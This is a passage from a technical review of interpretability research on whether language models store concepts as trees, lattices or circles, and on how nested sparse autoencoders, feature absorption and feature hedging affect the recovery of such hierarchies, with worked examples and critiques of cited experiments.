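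Sakata and colleagues do see a common organization in the shape of the vectors. They compared the sets of parent directions from different domains by how the points join into clusters and loops at increasingly coarse scales. On this measure, the average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, against 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of ordinary nouns. However, the parent directions had been passed through the inverted maps, averaged and scaled to length one, while the nouns' vectors came directly from the hidden layer. This difference could produce much of the gap. Their plots also show vectors separating by depth within a branch, such as Asia, but each depth has its own map, which could also cause the separation.

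A dictionary can represent separate directions for each domain by giving "Asia" and "mammal" a latent each. A single order for all the latents is harder to justify. In Sakata and colleagues' data, "Japan" and "dolphin" are both three steps below the top of their trees, and they aren't obviously equally general. Yet every prefix boundary cuts through places, animals and athletes at once, and the training objective orders them by frequency and length. At most, one could expect several hierarchies interleaved in one list, where order is meaningful only within a hierarchy, as with "Asia" and "Japan".

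Even within a domain, the grouping a model follows can change with the text, whereas a dictionary's latents keep the same order in every prompt. Sobotka and colleagues taught Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B one grouping of the invented names, then gave them prompts whose examples implied a second grouping. As the examples accumulated, the models' predictions came to follow the second grouping.

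## Concepts that do not form a tree

In a tree, every concept below the top has exactly one parent, so any two categories are either nested or disjoint. Most of the evidence so far comes from tree-structured material. Sakata and colleagues chose hierarchies in which every entry has one parent, and Nava and Wyart turned WordNet into a tree before testing their theory on it. Everyday concepts often do not fit a tree. A bat is both a mammal and a flying animal. Color and shape divide the same objects in two independent ways. The word "bat" has two unrelated meanings, and the days of the week form a cycle. A nested dictionary stores the order of its blocks but does not record each concept's parent, so some of these cases are much less of a problem for it than others.

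### Latents with more than one parent

Bussmann and colleagues linked latents across ordinary dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents and often got a directed acyclic graph, in which a latent can have more than one parent. Their published diagrams include only each latent's strongest parent, so they are trees by construction and don't show how common second parents were.

This evidence about concepts is weaker than it may seem, because none of these dictionaries was nested and a latent's two parents may represent the same category. For example, if the smaller dictionary has two near-duplicate latents for female words, both will pass the threshold to count as parents of "Lily". Ruling this out would require checking that each parent also fires without the other, as latents for "scientist" and "Germany" surely would.

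### A lattice of four animals

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, gives an exact description of hierarchies with several parents. It starts from a table of objects and attributes:

| | flies | has fur | has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | | yes | |
| bat | yes | yes | |
| sparrow | yes | | yes |
| trout | | | |

For a set of animals $A$, let $A'$ be the attributes that all of them have. For a set of attributes $B$, let $B'$ be the animals that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A' = B$ and $B' = A$. For example, the animals that fly are the bat and the sparrow, and flying is all they share, so ({bat, sparrow}, {flies}) is a concept. Only the sparrow has feathers, and it also flies, so feathers imply flight in this small table, and starting from "has feathers" gives the concept ({sparrow}, {flies, has feathers}).

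The table has eight possible sets of attributes, and they lead to six concepts:

- all four animals, with no shared attribute
- bat and sparrow, which fly
- dog and bat, which have fur
- sparrow, which flies and has feathers
- bat, which flies and has fur
- no animal, with all three attributes

One concept lies under another if its animals are a subset of the other's, which is the same as saying that its attributes include all of the other's. The bat concept lies directly under both the flying animals and the furry animals, and a tree would have to drop one of these links. (The empty concept at the bottom also has two parents, but it describes nothing.)

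This kind of order is a lattice. Any two concepts have a meet, the most general concept under both, and a join, the most specific concept above both. For example, the meet of "flying animal" and "furry animal" is "bat", and the join of "bat" and "sparrow" is "flying animal".

### Attributes as directions with thresholds

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that language models hold concepts in this form. Each attribute $m$ has a direction $\bar{\ell}_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with vector $\mathbf{v}_g$ has the attribute if

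$$\mathbf{v}_g \cdot \bar{\ell}_m \geq \tau_m.$$

The threshold cuts the space in two, and a concept with several attributes is the region on the required side of every cut. The four animals fit in two dimensions, with the dog at $(1, 0)$, the bat at $(1, 1)$, the sparrow at $(0, 1)$ and the trout at $(0, 0)$. The directions $(1, 0)$ for fur, $(0, 1)$ for flight and $(-1, 1)$ for feathers, each with a threshold of 0.5, reproduce the whole table.

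Real vectors do not separate so cleanly, so Xiong replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability, $\sigma(\alpha(\mathbf{v}_g \cdot \bar{\ell}_m - \tau_m))$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the boundary is. An object counts as having an attribute if this probability reaches a chosen confidence level. The main theorem states that the resulting concepts form a complete lattice. This is correct, but it would also be true of random vectors, since any table of objects and attributes generates a lattice. Xiong acknowledges in the proof that once the table is fixed, the rest is a standard result. The hypothesis therefore depends on the experiments, which test whether the model's table is the right one.

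For these, Xiong took concepts from five branches of WordNet and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o choose the attributes and fill in the table. Each object's vector is the tested model's last hidden state, averaged over the tokens of the object's names, so "German shepherd" is averaged with "alsatian". The attribute directions come from linear discriminant analysis, the method behind Park and colleagues' category vectors. Each attribute's threshold lies midway between the average projections of the objects with and without it. The table below gives F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which combine precision and recall, in percent. The baseline uses simple averages instead of discriminant directions.

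| Branch | Objects | Attributes | Attributes recovered | Baseline | Order recovered | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions score between 45 and 50 on the attributes. Gemma-7B does about as well as Llama, and Mistral-7B is somewhat weaker, especially at recovering the order. For plants in Mistral, the discriminant directions recover the order less well than the baseline (57.1 against 60.5), although the paper's text describes them as better throughout.

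The attribute scores are good evidence that one direction carries much of the information about an attribute. They are weaker evidence about attributes that cut across the taxonomy, because most animal attributes follow it. A direction for "mammal" would already predict fur quite well. Cases like flight, which bats share with birds but not with other mammals, distinguish a lattice from a tree, but they have little weight in an average over thousands of animals.

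To recover the order, Xiong gives each concept $A$ a profile $\pi_A$, which holds its average projection on every attribute direction and is scaled to length one. The score for "$A$ falls under $B$" is

$$\frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(x) = \log(1 + e^x).$$

The score is meant to be high when $A$ has the attributes that are prominent in $B$. But with 100 attributes, a typical entry of a profile is only about 0.1 in size, and for such small values the score is roughly a constant plus two terms. One is the similarity of the two profiles, which doesn't change if $A$ and $B$ are swapped. The other is the sum of $A$'s entries, which doesn't depend on $B$. The score can therefore do well by picking out similar pairs and labeling the one with more attributes as the child.

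WordNet also has few concepts with two parents to test. A tree of 7,342 animals would have 7,341 links, and Xiong lists 7,473, about 2% more. The other branches have 4 to 7% more links than a tree would. A method that assumed a tree could therefore score almost as well on this data as one that didn't.

The tests of meets and joins are more relevant, but they have a flaw. By definition, the meet of two concepts has the attributes of both, but Xiong's formula for scoring it takes the smaller of the two profile values for each attribute. With the four animals, "furry" is $(1, 0)$ and "flying" is $(0, 1)$, so the smaller values give $(0, 0)$, which is the trout. The larger values would give the bat, which has both attributes. The paper's examples of meets also look wrong. The top terms for "dog" and "wolf" include "hound", "terrier" and "beagle", none of which is a wolf. The joins for the same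 pair are more sensible, with "predator", "canine" and "mammal". On 200 pairs per branch, the method ranked the correct answers higher than both baselines did, but it is unclear what that ranking measures.

A lattice describes concepts better than a tree does. The experiments show that attributes are largely linear, but not yet that a model represents a concept with two parents as the overlap of both.

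### Room for a second parent

Suppose a model stores the bat this way, as $(2, 1, 1)$, with an animal part of length 2 and parts of length 1 for flight and fur, all at right angles. A nested dictionary can reconstruct this vector exactly if its latents for "flying" and "furry" point along the refinements, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. Both fire along with the animal latent, and the three contributions add up to the bat's vector.

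If the two latents instead point along the whole category vectors, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$, their sum counts the animal part twice. The squared error is 4 if each latent contributes its full vector, and still 0.44 with the best possible activations. Refinements are therefore more useful when a concept has several parents than in a tree, where one whole vector is enough. A prefix that contains the animal latent pushes training toward refinements.

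Sparsity pushes the other way, because a single "bat" latent could replace the three latents now active for a bat, or four if bats have a remainder of their own. Nesting protects each parent separately. If "furry" is in the first block while "flying" and "bat" share the third, the bat latent can absorb "flying", but training discourages it from absorbing "furry". Reconstructing the links from activations might then reveal only one parent, even though the model has two.

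### Color, shape and composed latents

Objects can be classified by attributes such as color and shape, neither of which falls under the other. "Red triangle" therefore has two parents, "red" and "triangle", and may be nothing more than their sum. If so, a dictionary that learns the two parents separately can represent it without a third feature.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to combine independent concepts into single latents, a problem that Bussmann and colleagues call feature composition. With ten colors and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 20 latents to store them separately, and two latents fire for every object. With 100 latents, it can store every combination and use only one per object. If the dictionary has enough latents, sparsity favors the second arrangement, and "red" and "triangle" no longer have their own latents, even if the model computes with them separately.

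A short prefix changes this calculation because 20 latents can cover all 100 combinations if they represent colors and shapes separately, but only 20 if each represents a composed concept such as "red triangle". Once "red" and "triangle" are in the prefix and fire, a later "red triangle" latent adds nothing. The benefit comes from the prefix being small, not from the order of the blocks, since "red" and "triangle" may well be in the same block. The argument assumes that the combinations are about equally common. If most red things in the text were triangles, even a short prefix might do better with the composed latent.

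Bussmann and colleagues tested for composition by training a second sparse autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. If many latents are mixtures of the same few components, the second dictionary can reconstruct them well. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions of an ordinary dictionary with 36,864 latents and 42% for a nested one of the same size, both trained on Gemma-2-2B. The nested dictionary's latents therefore share less structure, but still plenty. The measure also does not distinguish a composed latent such as "red triangle" from a "Lily" latent that has absorbed "female name", since both contain another concept's direction, so the drop could come largely from reduced absorption.

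In an appendix, Bussmann and colleagues test nested dictionaries on a model trained only on chess games. Chess positions are a good example of cross-classification because a piece's type, color and square can vary largely independently. Nested dictionaries matched the correct board features about as well as other designs when few latents were active, and somewhat worse when 150 or more were active, which Bussmann and colleagues note is a large number for a model with only 512 dimensions. The results are still what one would expect if nesting mainly helps where some concepts are more general than others.

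Cross-classification by gender and royalty also explains the parallelogram formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for such shapes among the decoder directions of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B by clustering the differences between pairs of latents, but found mostly noise. They then looked at the model's own activations in an early layer for word pairs such as Austria and Vienna, and found that differences in word length, such as that between "Switzerland" and "Bern", were distorting the shapes. The parallelograms became much clearer after they used linear discriminant analysis to remove such distractions.

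The cleaned-up shapes come from activations for pairs whose relation the researchers already knew, so they do not show that dictionaries contain such shapes. A good dictionary need not contain them. If it had separate latents for "royal" and "female", the parallelogram would appear in sums of latents, not among the individual latents.

### One word with unrelated senses

"Bat" the animal and "bat" the piece of sports equipment are two concepts with one spelling, though they look like a single concept with two parents. A hierarchy of senses such as WordNet can keep them apart, but a model's vectors may not. Xiong embeds each name without a sentence around it, so "bat" gets the same vector whichever sense the table is about.

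Whether a dictionary gives an ambiguous word one parent or two can depend on the layer. Li and colleagues note that many latents in early layers correspond to a single token. A latent for the token "bat" would fire in text about both zoology and baseball, and a test based on co-activation could give it a parent in each. In a later layer, where context has separated the two senses, a dictionary can have a latent for each sense, with its own parent. Nested training doesn't make this particularly harder or easier, since neither sense is more general than the other.

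### Groups without a parent

Latents can also form groups that have no general latent as a parent. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of 16,000 latents in layer 12 fired within the same 256 tokens. They split the latents into groups that tend to fire together and checked whether the decoder directions within a group also lie close together. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

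The match between co-activation and direction exceeded chance by 954 standard deviations on one measure and 74 on another. These figures rule out a random arrangement, but they are a poor guide to the strength of the relation, because with thousands of latents even a modest one is many standard deviations from chance. More importantly for nested dictionaries, the latents are grouped by topic, so a latent for commas and one for the word "theorem" may both belong to the mathematics group without either being a kind of mathematics. A prefix could include a latent for "mathematical text" that fires throughout such documents, but the clusters do not imply that the model has one.

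Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that in any space where sentences with similar meanings are close together, a sentence about blue boats will lie near sentences about blue things and near sentences about boats. These clusters follow from how meaning is distributed in text, and a dictionary may find them even if they are not the units the model computes with. The post adds that a tree has no obvious way to explain features that lie on a circle.

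### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles and defined what makes them different. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds are parts that are never active together. Siblings in a hierarchy are therefore reducible, and single directions are enough to represent them. A circle is not reducible, because knowing one coordinate of a point restricts the other no matter how the axes are rotated.

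Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing GPT-2 dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and scored each of 1,000 groups for irreducibility. The groups for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, and in each group the items lie in order around a circle. Days and months also form circles in Mistral 7B. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind and were unsure whether more exist.

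They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the hidden state from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state, so the plane clearly encodes the day that the model uses. It is less certain that the model computes the answer by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly. Later work on Llama by Feucht and colleagues (2026) suggests that a model can store a cyclic concept in a circle and do the arithmetic some other way.

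The circle of weekdays fits a nested dictionary better than the contrast between circle and tree suggests. Engels and colleagues note that the largest component in these groups is usually overall intensity, and that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone. All seven days share that component, so it can serve as the parent, "day of the week", with the circle made up of its refinements. An early latent for the shared part and seven later ones for the individual days would reconstruct every day.

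The two levels leave out the order of the days. For seven days evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine between the refinements is 0.62 for neighbors, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. If the days were interchangeable siblings, every pair would have a cosine of −0.17, the average of those three values. The decoder directions of the seven latents would still show which days are neighbors, but their positions in the list would not, since Monday is no more general than Thursday.

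This only works if the days are separate points with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues found a hint that something does lie between them. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifts toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this kind of test, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a different conclusion. Clock times shift a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", cause shifts of similar size. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance off the circle, along the difference between early and late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

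Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved toward the center as the odds became more even. In excerpts from web pages, the positions of a single day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text moves all the days together. When Gupta and colleagues put all seven days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

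The remaining evidence for seven separate states is that small changes to the layer 2 activation have little effect on later layers when the activation is near one of the days, but a large effect when it is between days. This evidence is somewhat weaker, because part of the pattern comes from the seven day names in the vocabulary, and researchers do not fully understand what such stable regions mean. Still, seven separate states are now the better description, and a dictionary with one latent per day suits them well.

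### Concepts without steps

Temperature, age and color vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted such concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found smooth curves and surfaces. Steering along them changed the model's outputs smoothly. This steering result calls for caution, because Gupta and colleagues found with weekdays that steering close to the output looks smooth even when steering in an early layer produces jumps. They left continuous concepts such as color to future work.

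A dictionary can represent a curve with a few latents that span the space containing it and fire together at varying strengths, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In practice they found a mixture of the two, with redundant latents that have no clearly separate roles. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that increasing the number of latents that cover a circle from 4 to 8 to 24 keeps lowering the loss slightly, so a dictionary may add latents there and leave rarer concepts with none.

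Tiling also makes the groups harder to find. Latents for "freezing" and "hot" cover the same concept but rarely fire on the same token, and their directions may not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for latents whose activations are strongly correlated or anti-correlated. They warn that grouping latents by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, may not be enough.

Tiling could lead a nested dictionary to produce a hierarchy that the model does not have. This is an inference from the dictionary's objective. A short prefix has room for only a few temperature latents, so each would have to cover a wide range, such as cold, mild or hot. Later blocks have room for narrower ranges within these. The result would look like parents and children even if the model stored temperature on a smooth curve with no levels. Training the dictionary again from a different starting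 point could expose this. Bhalla and colleagues observe that many different tilings can represent the same curve equally well, so the boundary between "mild" and "hot" could easily move between runs, whereas "bird" should fall under "animal" every time if the model itself separates the two.

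## Synthetic data with a known hierarchy

Retraining a dictionary can expose an unstable hierarchy, but a hierarchy that appears in every run could still come from the training objective. This is hard to check in a real language model because nobody has a list of its true concepts to compare with the latents. Researchers therefore build artificial activations by adding up feature vectors they choose, so they know which feature is the parent of which. All the evidence in this section comes from such data, except where the text names a language model.

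### One parent and one child

The smallest case can be worked out by arithmetic, without training. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $p$ is the parent and $c$ is what the child adds to it. The activation is $p$ on 30% of inputs, $p + c$ on 10%, and zero on the rest.

A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct all of this perfectly with either one latent for $p$ and one for $c$, or one for $p$ and one for $p + c$. In the second dictionary, the $p$ latent is inactive when the child is present, which is called absorption.

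| Latents, in order | Active latents per input | Error of the full dictionary | Error of a one-latent prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: $p$, then $c$ | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absorbed: $p$, then $p + c$ | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

As with the animal and bird vectors earlier, sparsity favors the absorbed pair, while reconstruction from a prefix that contains only the first latent favors the separate pair. With the separate pair, the prefix misses only $c$ on the 10% of inputs with the child, so the average squared error is 0.1. With the absorbed pair, it misses all of $p + c$ on those inputs, and since $p + c$ has squared length 2, the average squared error is 0.2.

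If every active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$, the totals are $0.1 + 0.5\lambda$ for the separate pair and $0.2 + 0.4\lambda$ for the absorbed one. The separate pair has the lower total whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. This barely restricts $\lambda$, because above 1 the penalty on a latent for $c$ exceeds the error it removes.

### The price of a short prefix

The first latent can do better still by not pointing exactly along $p$. With a linear encoder and no bias, the best single direction for the prefix is the leading eigenvector of the average of $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top$, which in the coordinates $(p, c)$ is

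$$0.3\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvector is $p + 0.30c$, about 17 degrees off the parent, and it lowers the prefix's error from 0.10 to 0.07. The latent now adds some $c$ to the reconstruction of every input that contains $p$. This raises the error from inputs with $p$ alone by about 0.025, but lowers the error from inputs with the child by about 0.055.

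Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. They computed the loss of a one-latent autoencoder for the same two probabilities, trying directions between the parent and the child, and found that the loss was lowest at a direction between the two. A sparsity penalty did not move this minimum, because the latent fires on the same 40% of inputs whether or not it is tilted toward the child. The minimum also stayed between the features when they swapped the probabilities, so that the child was present on three quarters of the parent's inputs. The eigenvector is then $p + 0.85c$, which is about 40 degrees from the parent and close to the direction of the child's full vector.

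In a nested dictionary, the full reconstruction pulls the first latent back toward $p$, because activations cannot be negative and the $c$ latent therefore cannot remove the surplus $c$ on inputs with $p$ alone. If the prefix and the full two-latent dictionary are weighted equally, the best first latent is roughly $p + 0.16c$, which is 9 degrees away from the parent $p$ even though the hierarchy is perfect.

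### A tree of twenty features

Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a nested dictionary on a small planted tree of features in 20 dimensions. Each dictionary had 20 latents, one for each feature. In the ordinary autoencoder, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, and the decoder directions of parents and children were very similar, as $p$ and $p + c$ are. In the nested dictionary, the parents kept firing, and nearly every latent aligned with one planted direction. The small overlaps that remained are consistent with a slight tilt from hedging.

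The nested dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, and a controller adjusted its sparsity toward the true average of 1.23 active features per input. These conditions were favorable, since nobody knows either number for a language model. The training details list the controller only for the nested dictionary, so better-tuned sparsity may explain part of its advantage.

### Correlation with and without a hierarchy

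Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues generated data from two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. They made $f_1$ active on 25% of inputs and varied how $f_2$ depended on it. They trained autoencoders with either one latent, which is too few for both features, or two.

| Chance of $f_2$ with $f_1$ / without it | Relation | One latent learns | Two latents learn |
|---|---|---|---|
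| 0.2 / 0 | hierarchy | $f_1$ plus about a quarter of $f_2$ | an absorbed pair |
| 0.2 / 0.1 | positive correlation | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, unless the sparsity penalty is high | both features |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | negative correlation | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ | both features |

They expect the absorbed pair from their earlier work. The eigenvector calculation gives 0.24 for the first row, close to the quarter they observed. A high sparsity penalty helps in the second row because $f_2$ also occurs alone there, so a latent that includes a share of $f_2$ fires on extra inputs, which increases its penalty. With a strict hierarchy there are no extra inputs. When the features were independent, the latent learned $f_1$ without mixing in $f_2$, although the decoder's constant term included 0.2 of $f_2$, which is the average value of $f_2$.

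The right-hand column shows that correlation alone does not produce a false parent in an ordinary dictionary with room for every feature. But the early prefixes of a nested dictionary are short by design, so correlation alone could produce a false parent there, as in the one-latent autoencoder.

To see both failures at once, Chanin and colleagues built a nested dictionary of four latents for one parent and three children, with the first latent as the prefix. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs, and each child on 15% of those. They multiplied the prefix's error by a weight $\beta$ and examined the first latent's encoder. With $\beta = 0$, an ordinary autoencoder, the encoder contained a negative amount of each child, so the latent switched off when a child appeared. When they trained the prefix only on its own error, the encoder contained a positive amount of each child. At $\beta = 0.25$,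 the two effects nearly canceled.

The weight needed for cancellation depends on how often a child occurs. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best one, about 0.17, left the rarest child slightly absorbed and the most common slightly hedged. Training also started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows how the objective changes a correct dictionary, but not that training would find one.

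They also looked for hedging in real dictionaries, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. Such movement suggests that the old latents had included parts of features that now have their own latents. The movement was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wide ones, and it was still above zero at 65,536. The first prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma dictionary has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is strong. Weighting each inner level about three quarters as much as the next larger level improved several benchmark scores over equal weights.

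This makes it harder to infer a hierarchy from decoder directions. An early latent that overlaps with a later one may be its parent, or it may include part of a correlated feature that did not fit in the prefix.

Chanin and colleagues say that absorption gets worse with more latents and hedging gets worse with fewer. The claim about absorption may be too simple. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports how well single latents detect known parent features in real data, for dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 latents. For words that start with "a", detection worsened as dictionaries grew, then improved again at the largest sizes.

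### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder rather than the loss. An ordinary encoder computes all its activations at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. It compares the activation with every decoder direction, picks the best match, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the search on what remains, the residual:

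$$j = \arg\max_i \; \mathbf{D}_i^\top \mathbf{r}, \qquad \mathbf{r} \leftarrow \mathbf{r} - (\mathbf{D}_j^\top \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{D}_j.$$

The bird from the earlier example is at $(2, 1.5)$. If one latent for "animal" points along $(1, 0)$ and one for the refinement points along $(0, 1)$, the animal latent matches best, with a dot product of 2, and leaves the residual $(0, 1.5)$. The refinement latent then accounts for that residual.

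The motivation is what Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality, in which directions at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, while directions at the same level may overlap freely. They present this as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' result, but it matches that result only if the direction for "bird" is the refinement, since the full bird vector in this example has a cosine of 0.8 with "animal".

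They prove only that, after each step, the residual is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. The next latent need not be orthogonal to that one, because it only has to match the residual well, so later steps can bring back some error along directions chosen earlier. In practice, they found residuals nearly orthogonal to all earlier choices. The selection rule also allows absorption. If the dictionary contains a latent along the whole bird vector, the rule picks it over the animal latent because its dot product is 2.5 rather than 2, and this leaves no residual for a second step. Any protection against absorption therefore has to come from the directions that training finds.

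Their synthetic test uses a tree adapted from Bussmann and colleagues', with 11 parents, three of which have three children each. They varied how much the planted directions within a level overlap and compared the learned overlaps with the true ones. Two ordinary autoencoders kept the relations within levels but absorbed parents into children. The nested dictionary kept the levels apart but pushed siblings apart too, giving them negative cosines that the planted features did not have. Matching pursuit recovered both kinds of structure when overlap was low or moderate. At high overlap it also lost accuracy, and eventually kept the levels apart only by losing the relations within them.

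Hedging would explain why the nested dictionary distorts siblings. Suppose the parent latent has picked up a tenth of each of its three children, giving it the direction $p + 0.1(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)$. To reconstruct $p + c_1$, the first child's latent must then supply $0.9c_1 - 0.1c_2 - 0.1c_3$, and the other two must correct for the parent in the same way. Any two of the three child latents then have a cosine of about −0.20, although the planted children are at right angles. Negative cosines between siblings in a trained dictionary may therefore be a side effect of the short prefix rather than a sign that the model treats the siblings as opposites.

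Costa and colleagues warn that their method may work poorly on flat or entangled data. The method builds a bias toward hierarchical levels into its encoder, much as the nested objective builds one into the loss.

### Larger tests from 2026

A tree of 20 features is weak evidence about a model with many thousands. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scaled the approach up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with three levels below the root and four children per branching point. Siblings never occur together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, so most features cannot have their own latent, and the same is surely true of features in language models.

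Nested dictionaries recovered the planted features best, both in the directions of their latents and in when the latents fired, even though they reconstructed the data relatively poorly. Their best F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most frequent features.

Matching pursuit, by contrast, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. It appears to exploit chance overlaps between directions, which are common when thousands of features share a small space. Costa and colleagues' test, which had 20 features, would probably not have revealed this, so I put more weight on the larger test.

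The larger test also suits nested dictionaries in several respects. The shortest prefix has 128 latents, the same as the number of trees. The generator fills the trees from the top down with progressively rarer features, and typical strength declines from 5 to 4, so general features are also the frequent and strong ones. This largely removes both ways that reconstruction could favor a specific feature over a general one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried trees six levels deep and varied the strength of the correlations, including no correlation. Nested dictionaries scored higher on recovery in every version, but all the versions contained trees.

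*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and grouped them into 128 pairs. The share of pairs in which the second feature (the child) depended on the first (the parent) varied from none to all. None of 200 ordinary autoencoders recovered the full set of features, and none merged a parent with its child under Plascencia's strict definition. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their directions were far from the planted ones and they used roughly 12 to 28 times too many active latents. Another 3,300 fits with a more common training procedure gave similar results.

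The share of nested pairs made little difference, but this is weak evidence about hierarchies because the dictionaries failed to find the features. Nesting a pair also made its child 32 times rarer, so the comparison mixes two changes. The result is more useful as a reminder that the arithmetic with $p$ and $c$ compares the best achievable losses, which trained dictionaries may not reach.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the same kind of arithmetic for families in which several children occur at once. Each child is a shared direction $v$ plus its own part of length $\alpha$. With $k$ children present, a latent for each costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error, while a single latent for $v$ costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper once

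$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

They call this outcome absorption, but here the parent replaces its children, which is the reverse of the failure in the Lily example. They give a lower threshold for nested dictionaries, $\alpha^2$, assuming the first level has already learned $v$. The formula matched the simulated costs in all 30 settings, but this mainly confirms the algebra because the simulation compares the same two strategies. Trained autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Every family in the generator has a parent, so these tests cannot produce a false parent.

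### Correlated features without a tree

Recovering a planted tree shows that a method works if its assumption is true. To test whether the training method itself produces the hierarchy, researchers would need to plant features that are correlated but have no parents and check whether parents appear anyway. Chanin and colleagues came closest with their pairs of correlated features, but they trained only ordinary autoencoders on them. Neither Bussmann and colleagues' study nor the two later comparisons included nested dictionaries trained on synthetic data without a tree.

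A calculation suggests that the danger is real. Let $a$ and $b$ be orthogonal unit vectors representing rain and umbrellas, neither of which is a kind of the other. Suppose $a$ occurs alone on 20% of inputs, $b$ alone on 20%, both on 20% and neither on 40%. The table compares three dictionaries that reconstruct this data perfectly when all their latents are used. In each, the prefix contains only the first latent.

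| Latents, in order | Active latents per input | Error of the one-latent prefix |
|---|---|---|
| $a$; $b$ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $a + b$, firing only when both occur; $a$; $b$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $a + b$, firing when either occurs; $a - b$; $b - a$ | 1.0 | 0.2 |

An ordinary autoencoder's loss is lowest with the second dictionary, which uses the fewest active latents. The nested objective adds the prefix's error and is lowest with the third, as long as the penalty per active latent is less than 0.5. In that dictionary, rain alone is half of $a + b$ plus half of $a - b$. The first latent is active whenever one of the others is, and both of the others are at right angles to it. It therefore meets the activation implication and hierarchical orthogonality criteria for a parent, even though the data has no hierarchy. Someone naming the latents might call the first one "wet weather" and treat umbrellas as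 its child.

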